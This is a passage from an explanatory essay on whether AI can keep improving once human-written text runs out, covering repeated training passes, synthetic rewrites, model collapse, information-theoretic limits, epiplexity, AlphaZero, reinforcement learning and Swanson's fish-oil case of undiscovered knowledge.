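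The estimate thus relies on two extrapolations and assumes infinite computing power. The best combination that was actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, saved a factor of 3.75, and the best single model saved a factor of 2.09. Both savings are large, and they come on top of the gains from repetition, because the standard method already used the best number of passes over the text.

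Running five or eight models at once takes a lot of compute, but a developer may not have to. Kim and colleagues had eight combined models generate text, then trained a single model of 300 million parameters on that text together with the original. The single model kept 83% of the improvement gained by combining the eight.

Kim and colleagues also tried the approach on a real model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. They trained eight copies on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text and combined them. The combination averaged 40.6% across three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. Part of the gain came from training in smaller batches, which was not done for the model trained on the full collection, so the comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit.

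If a fivefold saving held at the scale of the whole web, it would be like having five times as much text. If training sets kept growing 2.4-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI gives, demand would use up the extra in less than two years, and any other fixed saving would also only delay exhaustion.

In a June 2026 follow-up, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues found a smaller improvement that adds to the gain from strong weight decay. They trained models on two versions of each passage, one intact and one with random tokens hidden. A model can't rely on memorising an exact passage if parts of it keep disappearing. With 100 million unique tokens, the method lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that using the method is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text, though each pass takes more computing power.

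Xu and colleagues also tested a claim by several researchers that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in randomly hidden tokens, learn more from repeated text than ordinary models do. They reproduced this advantage with the usual weight decay, but it largely disappeared when they gave both kinds of model strong weight decay. Most of the advantage had come from training the ordinary models with too little weight decay.

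In Xu and colleagues' training runs, having less text raised the loss more for larger models, whereas the Chinchilla formula predicts the same increase whatever the model's size. If that pattern continues at larger scales, a shortage of text would hold back large models more than the formula predicts.

### Rewriting the text

Another way to get more from a document is to have a model restate it in a different form. A page about a volcano might become a list of questions and answers or a table of eruptions. Training then presents the same facts in new wordings and a new order. This may help the trained model recall them, especially when a question reverses the original order.

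*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that mostly rules out an obvious explanation for any benefit from rewriting. Under that explanation, the rewriting model was trained on more text than the model it helps to train, so its rewrites just pass on knowledge from that other text.

1. They took 5 billion tokens of educational web pages, all collected before 2023 to keep out most AI-written text.
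2. They trained a model on one pass through those pages.
3. They taught it to follow rewriting instructions, using 7 million tokens of examples from GLM-5.2, a much stronger model.
4. That model rewrote the pages many times over as mathematical explanations, lists of questions and answers, tables and tutorials.
5. They trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the human text and the rewrites.

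They did this for four model sizes between 550 million and 3 billion parameters, with six mixtures and eight computing budgets, and counted the computing used to produce the rewrites as part of the budget. The smallest budget would have been enough for three passes over the human text, and the largest for 24.

At every model size, the best mixture beat the best run on human text alone, even when Roberts and colleagues stopped the human-only runs at the most favourable number of passes. The losses below are for the 3-billion-parameter model at the largest budget, measured in bits per byte and averaged over 16 kinds of text.

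| Training text | Loss, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Human text only, 24 passes | 1.512 |
| Human text only, best point saved during that run | 1.241 |
| Rewrites only | 1.264 |
| Mixture with 71% rewrites | about 1.16 |

Training on the mixture covered the human text about five times, interleaved with some 58 billion tokens of rewrites, equivalent to nearly 12 different versions of the whole collection. The rewrites did not need to be especially good. Roberts and colleagues had two language models compare them with rewrites from SmolLM2, a small open model trained on far more text, and the models chose SmolLM2's version more often at every size.

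On exam-style questions, however, the 3-billion-parameter model did better with human text alone until the budget exceeded six passes, and the smallest model did better with human text alone at every budget but one. The 7 million tokens from GLM-5.2 also let in some outside knowledge, though they amount to only about 0.14% of the human text.

A bigger reservation is that the baseline may have been weak. The models trained only on human-written text got worse after three passes, while Kim and colleagues' models, with weight decay tuned for repeated text, did best with 8 to 16 passes. Similarly strong regularisation might have helped the human-only models close some of the gap. The experiment shows that rewriting beats ordinary repetition, but not how much it adds to the best known way of repeating text.

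Roberts and colleagues also report that the models trained on mixtures consistently outperformed their same-size rewriters. This result is less impressive because each rewriter had read the human text only once, while the new models had at least three times as much compute.

Roberts and colleagues' second experiment was the stronger test of whether a model can surpass the model that rewrote its training text. Human text was plentiful, and SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, did the rewriting. They trained a model with 22 billion parameters on about 74 billion tokens, 32% of them rewrites, using roughly a tenth of the computing power that had gone into training SmolLM2.

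| | Human text only | 32% rewrites | SmolLM2, the rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss over 16 kinds of text, bits per byte | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |
| Kinds of text on which it beat the rewriter | 6 | 10 | – |

The rewriter was therefore not a hard limit, but the new model was still slightly behind it on average, and some of the new model's ten wins were tiny. The new model did best on encyclopedia and news text and worst on computer code, which SmolLM2 had been trained on and the human text largely lacked. For some common kinds of web text, including Wikipedia, the best share of rewrites was zero at every fitted budget. Much of the average gain in this experiment probably came from what SmolLM2 had learned elsewhere, so the same-size experiment is better evidence that a model can learn more from its own text.

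How much rewriting helps also depends on the human text. When Roberts and colleagues repeated part of the work with a stronger collection of web pages, rewrites still helped, but less.

### Model collapse

The best-known objection to training on model-written text is model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024. If each new model learns from the previous model's output, errors build up and the output loses variety. The survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data.

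An example with people's heights shows how the variety disappears. Suppose the true standard deviation is 10 centimetres, so the variance is 100. A very simple "model" records the average and variance of ten people's heights, then generates ten new heights from a bell curve with those two values. The next model is given only those ten new heights and does the same.

Ten heights lie closer to their own average than to the true average, so the variance of a sample of ten is, on average, nine tenths of the true variance. The expected variance falls from 100 to 90 after the first model, 81 after the second and 73 after the third. After ten models it is 35, and after fifty it is below 1, so everyone has nearly the same height.

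A larger sample slows the decline but doesn't stop it. With 1,000 heights, each generation still loses a tenth of a percent. Language models can lose rare words and facts in a similar way, because whatever one model fails to produce is missing from the next model's training data.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers don't have to throw the human data away. Suppose each model in the example learns from the ten real heights plus everything that earlier models generated. The first model still loses 10% of the variance, but the second loses only 2.5% and the third 1.1%, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total data. After ten models the expected variance is 85, and it never falls below 84, no matter how many models follow.

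Later theoretical work supports both sides. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis on the limits of AI systems, proves that bell-curve models like the ones in the example must collapse if synthetic data replaces the real data in every generation. It also finds that keeping as little as 1% real data changes this result. But *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further.

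That second result matters most to a developer who could have used more human text instead. A developer who has run out of human text has to compare synthetic text with another pass over the old collection, and repeated passes eventually stop helping too.

Experiments with language models mostly support keeping the human text and adding synthetic text to it. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over a thousand models of up to 3 billion parameters on mixtures of web pages and synthetic text. When the synthetic text was rephrased web pages, the best mixtures contained about 30% of it, and training on rephrased text alone gave worse results than training on the original pages. Models trained with textbook-style synthetic text did show signs of collapse, so the type of synthetic text matters as well as the amount.

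Kim and colleagues had a model of 300 million parameters generate text without any prompt, then trained a new model of the same size and design on that text plus the original 200 million tokens. The new model performed clearly better than the first model, its teacher, and its loss was about as low as the 3.43 they had estimated for a single model of unlimited size. Without the original human text, training on generated text might well have led to collapse. They suggest that learning from a teacher works a bit like combining two models, because the new model starts from different random parameters and learns some patterns that the teacher did not.

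Roberts and colleagues' results fit the same pattern, since their 3-billion-parameter model did worse when trained on rewrites alone than on the mixture. But all three studies cover only one round of synthetic text, so they provide little evidence about what happens after many rounds, especially if later developers collect web pages that earlier models wrote and mistake them for human text.

### From billions of tokens to trillions

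All this evidence comes from small experiments. Kim and colleagues used at most 1.6 billion unique tokens for the models they trained from scratch, and Roberts and colleagues used 5 billion in their same-size experiment. The web holds roughly 100 trillion usable tokens, or 20,000 times the larger figure.

The repetition laws show how risky it is to extrapolate that far. Epoch AI expected demand for text to meet supply with a training run of about 400 trillion tokens. Such a run could train a 20-trillion-parameter model on 100 trillion tokens, read four times. Lovelace and colleagues fitted their law separately to their own runs and to those of Muennighoff and colleagues. For this model, the two sets of constants lead to opposite conclusions about the last three passes.

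| Constants fitted to | Reduction in loss from more reading | Overfitting penalty | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelace and colleagues' runs | 0.002 | 0.014 | Harmful |
| Muennighoff and colleagues' runs | 0.009 | 0.002 | Helpful |

The penalty depends on the ratio of parameters to unique tokens, so it stays the same if both grow together, but the benefit of rereading shrinks as the collection grows. Whether repetition still helps at that scale depends on P, which was eight times larger in one set of small experiments than in the other. Epoch AI's effective stock of 300 to 500 trillion tokens assumes that repetition still helps.

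Repeating text is safer for overtrained models like those companies have been building, although overtraining also uses up fresh text faster. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 had over 200 unique tokens per parameter, compared with 5 for the imaginary model. Even with Lovelace and colleagues' less favourable constants, three more passes over its 15 trillion tokens would have reduced the loss by 0.005 and added a penalty of only 0.0003.

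A forecast about rewriting has already failed at a much smaller scale. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted a scaling law to models of up to 600 million parameters. According to Roberts and colleagues, the law projected that paraphrased text would stop helping models with more than 7 billion parameters. Their own 22-billion-parameter model still benefited from rewrites, although it also had plenty of human text.

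For training runs on trillions of tokens, the available evidence is mostly what developers choose to do. Upstage repeated its best text for Solar Open 2, and NVIDIA used synthetic web text for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Both companies presumably tested the alternatives on smaller models first. But they have not published comparisons of full-size runs with and without the repeated or synthetic text, so outsiders can't tell how much either contributed.

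## Whether computation can add knowledge without new data

The gains from rewriting are surprising because a basic theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, seems to rule them out. Under this theorem, processing data cannot increase the information it contains about its source. By that reasoning, a model that repeatedly rewrote the web would add nothing to what people wrote. This is the strongest theoretical argument that progress must stop once the text runs out.

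### The data processing inequality

The theorem is about three things in a chain. W is something in the world, X is data about it, and Y is anything that someone makes from X without any other access to W. Then

I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

I(X;W), the mutual information of X and W, is the average number of bits by which learning X reduces uncertainty about W. The quantity comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The theorem covers every way of making Y from X, including ways that use random numbers. The two sides are equal if Y keeps all the information about W that X contains.

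Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in another room, and a witness reports the result correctly 90% of the time. The report reduces the uncertainty about the result from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so it carries 0.53 bits of information. If the witness tells a friend, who also passes the message on correctly 90% of the time, the friend's version is right 82% of the time and carries only 0.32 bits. Someone who studies the original report for a year, or rewrites it in fifty styles, will still have at most 0.53 bits about the coin and guess wrong one time in ten.

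For AI, W is the world, X is all the text people have written, and Y is a trained model or its synthetic text. By the theorem, Y can't contain more information about the world than X does.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single finished object, such as one book, whereas mutual information doesn't because it requires probabilities. The complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest computer program that prints x and stops. A million repetitions of "01" have very low complexity because a one-line program can print them. The first million binary digits of π also have very low complexity, even though they look random. For a million coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the list of results.

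If a program f turns x into a new string f(x), then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a constant that depends on the programming language but not on x. The reason is simple: one way to print f(x) is to run the shortest program for x and then run f on the result. Synthetic text can therefore be no more complex than the original text, the model and any random numbers put together. Software normally generates those random numbers from a short seed, so even they add very little.

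### Learners with limited computing power

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, don't dispute either theorem, but argue that both ignore how much computation is needed. For example, the product of two secret 300-digit primes determines both primes, so in Shannon's theory anyone who has the product has no uncertainty about them. In practice, nobody could find them with an ordinary computer. The same problem arises in mathematics. The axioms already settle which theorems follow, so in this sense a proof contains no information, though mathematicians clearly see it differently.

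Finzi and colleagues therefore define information for a learner that can only run a limited number of computing steps, T. Any program P that runs within that limit and assigns probabilities to data X can be used to compress the data. The compressed version has two parts, the program itself and the surprises that remain, so its average length in bits is

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Let P* be the program that makes this total as small as possible. The two parts then get their own names.

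- Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the length of P*. It measures how much structure the learner can extract from the data.
- Time-bounded entropy is the average remaining surprise, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]. It measures how much of the data still looks random to the learner.

Pure noise has high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity. Endless repetitions of "01" have almost none of either, while text has a lot of both.

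With these definitions, computation can create information. A pseudorandom generator, the kind of program that cryptography relies on, stretches a short seed of k bits into a long string of n bits. The output has only k bits of entropy by Shannon's measure, but Finzi and colleagues prove that it has nearly n bits for any learner with a realistic amount of computing power, assuming secure generators exist. All of the new information is apparent randomness, however, and the epiplexity stays close to zero, so creating structure takes a different sort of computation.

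The estimate of epiplexity is roughly the area between a model's loss curve during training and the curve's final level. Suppose the loss is 8 bits per token over the first million tokens, 5 bits over the second million and 4 bits from then on. The loss is above its final level by 4 bits per token for the first million tokens and by 1 bit for the second million, so the model has extracted about 5 million bits of structure. The area is zero for noise, because the loss never falls, and tiny for a trivial pattern, because the loss falls at once. It is large only when the model keeps improving on the data for a long time.

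This shortcut isn't rigorous. In a more careful method, researchers train a second model on text that the first one generates, and add up the gap between the two models' predictions throughout training. The shortcut usually gives a figure several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

### Three simple rules

The clearest demonstration uses elementary cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible combinations of three cells, and so 2^8 = 256 possible rules. The experiment went like this:

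1. Finzi and colleagues picked the rules numbered 15, 30 and 54.
2. They filled rows of 64 cells at random and ran a rule for 1,000 steps, to get past the unusual patterns at the start. The row they ended up with was the input.
3. They ran the rule for 48 more steps. The new row was the target.
4. They trained language models of many sizes to predict the target from the input, and estimated both quantities for 100 million tokens of targets.

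| Rule | A cell's new value | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Falls quickly, then levels off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Doesn't fall | Highest | Almost none |
| 54 | Its own value, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

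The two classical measures don't distinguish between these three rules. In each case the input determines the target, so the target adds no Shannon information, and each rule fits in a line of code. All three also take the same amount of compute to run.

A model with limited computing power can learn different things from each rule. Rule 15 shifts the row sideways and flips every cell at each step. After 48 steps the flips cancel out, leaving only the shift, which a model learns quickly. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the model can't predict the result. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide. A model without enough computing power to work through all 48 steps can still learn how these patterns move and what happens when they meet, even though they aren't part of the rule's definition.

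A second experiment suggests that this knowledge is a substitute for computing power. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 54 for 64 steps and compared models that predicted the last row directly with models that first wrote out the rows in between. With little computing power, the direct models did better, and their epiplexity rose as they received more. Past a certain amount, the step-by-step models suddenly did better and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because these models had learned the rule and were running it. Finzi and colleagues don't expect this to happen with natural text at any realistic amount of computing power.

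Epiplexity counts structure whether or not it is useful, so a high figure doesn't guarantee a better model. A chess experiment provides some evidence that higher epiplexity helps. The team wrote out the same games in two ways, with the final board position either after the moves or before them. Guessing the moves from the final position is much harder than working out the position from the moves. Models trained with the board first had higher loss and higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples, both kinds of model solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the board-first model was much better at judging which side was ahead. Reordering the data changed what the model learned even though it added no information in the classical sense.

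None of this makes a fixed collection of text inexhaustible. Finzi and colleagues also apply the shortcut to the Chinchilla law. For a model of unlimited size that reads D tokens once, the area under the curve comes to

β/(1 − β) × B × D^(1−β)

With the corrected constants, 100 trillion tokens, about the usable stock on the indexed web, contain about 150 gigabytes of structure. A trillion-parameter model could store about three times that much at 3.6 bits per parameter. The 150-gigabyte estimate is crude because it extrapolates far beyond the experiments and the shortcut tends to overestimate. The exponent is probably more informative. Ten times as much text gives only about four times as much structure, and once the model is large enough, more computing power adds no more structure.

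### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, is the best test case because its developers gave it the rules of a board game such as chess but no human games to learn from. For each position, a neural network gave a probability for each move and estimated who would win. A search then tried out promising continuations, which usually led to better moves than the network's first guesses. The program played itself many times, and after each batch of games, training adjusted the network to better predict the moves the search had chosen and the results of the games. The improved network made the next searches better. AlphaZero ended up playing far better than any human.

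Finzi and colleagues point out that, oddly, AlphaZero learned almost nothing by the classical measure of Kolmogorov complexity. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training program is short, but the finished network has tens of millions of parameters. Since the rules, the program and a random seed are enough to reproduce the network, its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny.

They conclude that the knowledge came from the computing itself, thousands of hours of it on Google's specialised chips. The rules determine which moves are good, but working out which ones takes computation. With unlimited computing power, a short program could follow every possible game to its end and pick the best move, so no network would be needed. The network replaces that search, which no real computer can complete, much as the travelling patterns replace running rule 54.

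Chess is a very favourable case, though. The rules describe the game completely, so a simulated game is as good as a real one. The program can work out the result of each game by itself. Self-play also nearly always gives it something to learn from, because one side can win even when both play badly, and the opponent improves at the same pace.

Most subjects, unlike chess, have no complete set of exact rules to simulate. In medicine, for example, no program can test a new treatment on a simulated patient and get a result as reliable as a checkmate was for AlphaZero. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues in The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data is 'a big mistake'* that any simulation of the world is "microscopic" because the world is so complex, and that nobody can make synthetic data for other people's minds. He adds that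 someone has to decide what synthetic data to generate, so the process still depends on human judgement.

### Whether imitating people limits a model to human level

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Sutton think AI can get only so far by learning from human writing. *deepmind built an ai that invents* quotes them as writing that imitation in isolation "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence". Crouse (2025) reports in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* that they also see the knowledge extracted from human data as "rapidly approaching a limit" in mathematics, coding and science. However, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience.

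One reply is that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The author only had to multiply the primes, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor each product to predict what comes next. Finzi and colleagues quote a similar example from Sutskever, in which a model has to solve the case to predict the murderer's name at the end of a detective story, while the author could choose the murderer first and then invent the clues.

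Finzi and colleagues tested the idea with rule 30. They ran it for four steps on 32 random cells, hid up to five of the starting cells from the models, and trained them to predict the result. The program that generates this data only applies the rule, but a model that predicts the data well must infer the hidden cells from the part of the result it has already seen. The models learned to do this as accurately as is possible, so they acquired an ability that the program never used.

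But the computing power the models needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if they were trying every combination. Five hidden cells have 32 combinations, and fifty have about a quadrillion. Yudkowsky is right that the training objective has no ceiling at human level, but a model can still fail at the hard parts. For example, training on lists of products is unlikely to teach a model to factor 600-digit numbers, however long it trains.

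The other reply is that a model learns from many people, who don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose every player in a chess position finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six mistakes, each 10% of the time. A model that imitates the players exactly also finds the best move 40% of the time, but if it always picks the move to which it assigns the highest probability, it finds the best move every time.

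A setting called the temperature, τ, controls this. Software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same. In the example, the best move's probability rises from 40% to 73% at τ = 0.5 and to 98% at τ = 0.25. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model that imitates a group exactly can't beat the group's best member on average if all members face the same situations equally often. At a low temperature the model can beat that member, because its choice works like a majority vote.

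They tested this with about a billion games from the chess site Lichess. They trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the games as plain text, without giving them the rules, a board or the players' ratings. They trained each model only on games by players below a certain rating. They then had each model play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, and counted a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

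| Highest rating in the training games | Model's rating at τ = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1450 to 1500 |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | No higher than the players' |

Most of the gain came from a small number of positions, presumably those where weak players often blunder in different ways. That would also explain why the third model failed. The researchers found less variety in the stronger group's moves, so a vote had fewer scattered mistakes to remove, and voting doesn't remove mistakes that everyone makes.

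New Lichess players start at a rating of 1500, so these models are far below the best humans. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. They also prove that when experts have different specialities and guess at random outside them, a model trained on all of them can outperform each one across the whole range. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this skill selection and add a third route, skill generalisation. So if human writing does set a ceiling, it is closer to the ability of an imaginary person with every specialist's knowledge and fewer careless errors than to that of any real expert.

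### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

Reinforcement learning could take a model past even that ceiling, because it rewards any attempt that is marked correct, for example by an answer key or a set of program tests, even if no person would have written it. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches the model anything new. If it only brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, the supply of text still sets the limit.

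*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the best-known case that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities a model already has. It used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 60%, pass@1 rises from 1% to 60%, but pass@256 rises only from 92% to nearly 100%. By this measure, the model could already solve the problem and has only become more reliable.

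One study compared open models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better when given one attempt at each problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and overtook them in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. In another run, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved within 256 attempts fell because the model had lost some rare solutions.

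A model given hundreds of attempts may guess some answers correctly. Yue and colleagues checked by hand the 25 hardest problems that the original model had solved on one test, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. The same pattern appeared in coding, where passing a full set of program tests by luck is almost impossible. Their further claim, that the trained models' reasoning was already likely under the original model, is less well supported because that analysis used only two problems.

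They also found that a small model could solve more problems after learning from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. That fits their view that new abilities have to come from outside the model. But DeepSeek had trained R1 with reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't settle where R1's abilities came from.

Some replies dispute the measure. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and reports that by this measure trained models do better than base models at every number of attempts. This is hard to reconcile with the manual checks by Yue and colleagues, though those covered few problems.

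*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) takes problems that the original model failed in all 256 attempts and tests the model on them again during training. The model became able to solve some of them but lost the ability to solve other problems, so the gains were not visible in the total number solved. Part of this could be chance. A model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem fails 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, and might well succeed in the next 256 attempts without any training. Chance is a harder explanation to apply to a second experiment, in which training used only problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, and pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the original model's.

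The most convincing counterexample comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which turned an old puzzle game about sorting robots into a small programming language that no model could have seen before. In one set of puzzles, the model must write a program that accepts only tapes containing a certain sequence of colours. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters made 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles and solved none of them.

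Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help, because there were no successes to reward. Sun and colleagues therefore began by giving partial credit for each test case that a program passed. With this training, the model began to write fully correct programs, but in under 1% of attempts. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate barely changed for about 450 training steps, then rose sharply. The final model solved all 100 test puzzles.

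Trained models could also combine skills they had practised separately when working with related programs that simulate bouncing balls, but they did poorly when a problem needed a different kind of idea, such as noticing that a special starting position makes the ball repeat its path forever.

So the main obstacle seems to be the lack of any successful attempt, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues. Something outside the model, such as partial credit or a series of easier problems, has to make the first successes possible. AlphaZero never had this difficulty, because self-play produces winners from the first game. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar consensus that training mostly sharpens what a model can already do, but may produce new behaviour near the edge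 of its abilities.

The two sides may also disagree less than their wording suggests. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will solve the problem 36% of the time. Training has only improved 20 existing skills, but the model can now do something it almost never could before. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites experiments in which models learned to combine existing skills, but notes that it is less clear whether they can learn completely new ones.

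Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and left open whether much longer training would change the result. Their models were small, and the companies with the largest models spend far more on reinforcement learning. Their paper is good evidence about what a modest amount of reinforcement learning did in 2025, but weak evidence for a permanent limit.

### What the theorems still forbid

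All of these results are consistent with the data processing inequality. AlphaZero learned the consequences of rules it already had. The chess models that outplayed the people they learned from were trained on the games of many players, which together contain more information about good moves than any one player's games. Likewise, if three independent witnesses are each right 90% of the time, the majority will be right 97% of the time. A fourth report compiled from their three adds no new information.

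The theorem also applies only when the model has no other source of information about the world. A web search, a sensor or an experiment provides one, as does an answer key if people had to measure or look up the answers. A program that checks proofs or chess moves is not such a source, because it only applies rules. Reinforcement learning can therefore bring in new facts about the world, but only if the checker has access to them.

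Without such a route, computation can't help with facts that the data doesn't bear on. If X is independent of W, then I(X;W) is zero, and so is I(Y;W) for any Y computed from X. Yesterday's coin toss doesn't help a model predict today's, however much computation it uses. For most real questions, the data contains some information about the answer but doesn't settle it. Suppose nobody has counted the fish in a certain lake. A model trained on text about similar lakes can narrow the number down, and a better model can probably narrow it down further, up to the limit of what the text implies. Many counts will still fit everything people have written, and no amount of computation can pick out the right one.

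## New results derived from what is already known

Many questions have answers that follow from what people already know, even though nobody has written the answers down. The product of two random 50-digit numbers, for example, has almost certainly never appeared in print, yet the rules of arithmetic fix every digit. Developers could therefore collect every text in the world and still be missing most of what follows from those texts. Other questions, such as how many fish are in a lake, require observations that no amount of computation can replace. How much AI can progress by deriving new results depends on whether models can find consequences that matter and that people have missed.

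### How a proof can be informative

People plainly learn things from proofs, yet the standard theory of information implies that a valid proof's conclusion adds no information to its premises. In that theory, a statement carries information by ruling out possibilities, and the conclusion rules out only possibilities that the premises already ruled out. The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this puzzle the "scandal of deduction" in *Logic, Language-Games and Information* (1973).

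A result can follow from what is already known and still be new. For example, the printed numbers in a proper Sudoku allow only one solution, but someone seeing the puzzle for the first time doesn't yet know what goes in the empty squares.

Hintikka answered by distinguishing depth information from surface information. Depth information counts only the possibilities that are consistent with the premises, and no proof can increase it. Surface information also counts possibilities that look open because nobody has noticed the contradiction in them. A proof exposes such contradictions, so it can increase surface information. Hintikka worked with a logic that can express "every" and "some", and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can always tell whether a statement in that logic contains a contradiction.

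D'Agostino and Floridi (2009) object in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* that Hintikka's measure assigns no information to proofs that use only "and", "or" and "not", although some of those proofs are extremely hard to find. Sudoku needs only those words, so by Hintikka's measure the solver still learns nothing. The measures of Finzi and colleagues avoid this problem because they depend on how much computing the learner can do.

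### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

People can also miss a consequence because its premises are in different places. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, described this problem in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986). In one of his examples, a scientist proposes a theory without knowing that a published observation already refutes it. In another, one paper reports that A affects B and a second reports that B affects C, but nobody has put the two together.

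Swanson found a real case of the missing link in medicine, which he published the same year. People with Raynaud's syndrome have attacks in which cold or stress cuts off the blood flow to their fingers and toes. His reasoning went like this:

1. Papers on Raynaud's syndrome reported that patients tended to have thicker blood, platelets that clumped more easily and blood vessels that narrowed too readily.
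2. Papers on diet reported that fish oil made blood thinner, reduced clumping and relaxed blood vessels.
3. The two groups of researchers did not cite each other, and Swanson found no paper proposing fish oil for Raynaud's.
4. So fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome.

DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989) tested fish oil in a trial of 32 patients with Raynaud's, using olive oil for the comparison group. After six weeks, the median time that patients on fish oil could stand the cold before an attack had risen from 31 minutes to about 47. Among patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, the researchers could no longer trigger an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. With groups that small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in fish oil's favour about one time in eight. Patients whose Raynaud's came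 from another disease did not improve.

The published findings made Swanson's idea plausible but did not prove it, because a treatment can improve three measurements and still fail to help the patient. In mathematics, joining two published results can settle a question outright. Paul Erdős offered $1,000 for the solution to a problem about sets of whole numbers. Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon disproved his conjecture in 2025, using ChatGPT to write a proof that a computer could check. But Marshall Hall had already published a counterexample in 1947, years before Erdős offered the prize, which made it a hidden refutation of the kind Swanson described.

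### Patel's question

Swanson found his link by reading. A language model has been trained on both literatures, so it should have an advantage. In 2023 Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why models that had memorised nearly all human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel expected that even a moderately intelligent person with so much in memory would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure, much like the fish oil case. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025) reproduces his question in full.

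According to the writer Noah Carl, Amodei replied that he was not sure but expected scaling to change this. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen, who co-writes Marginal Revolution, joked that the models probably had made such connections and nobody had asked them. By February 2025 he found that less clear, and Patel said he had heard no good answers.

Part of the answer is probably that models often fail to combine two stored facts even when a question specifies both, and discovery also requires choosing which facts to combine. Suppose medicine has 20,000 topics, which make about 200 million pairs. If one pair in ten million hides a useful connection, there are 20 to find. A model that judges each pair correctly 99% of the time would find nearly all 20, but it would also wrongly accept about two million worthless pairs. Under these assumptions, generating connections is easy, but identifying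 the useful ones is hard.

People can easily mistake finding a published result for discovering a new one. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing them, replied that the model had only found published solutions he had not known about. Finding them is useful, and Swanson would have approved, but Patel was asking for new discoveries.

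### The unit distance conjecture

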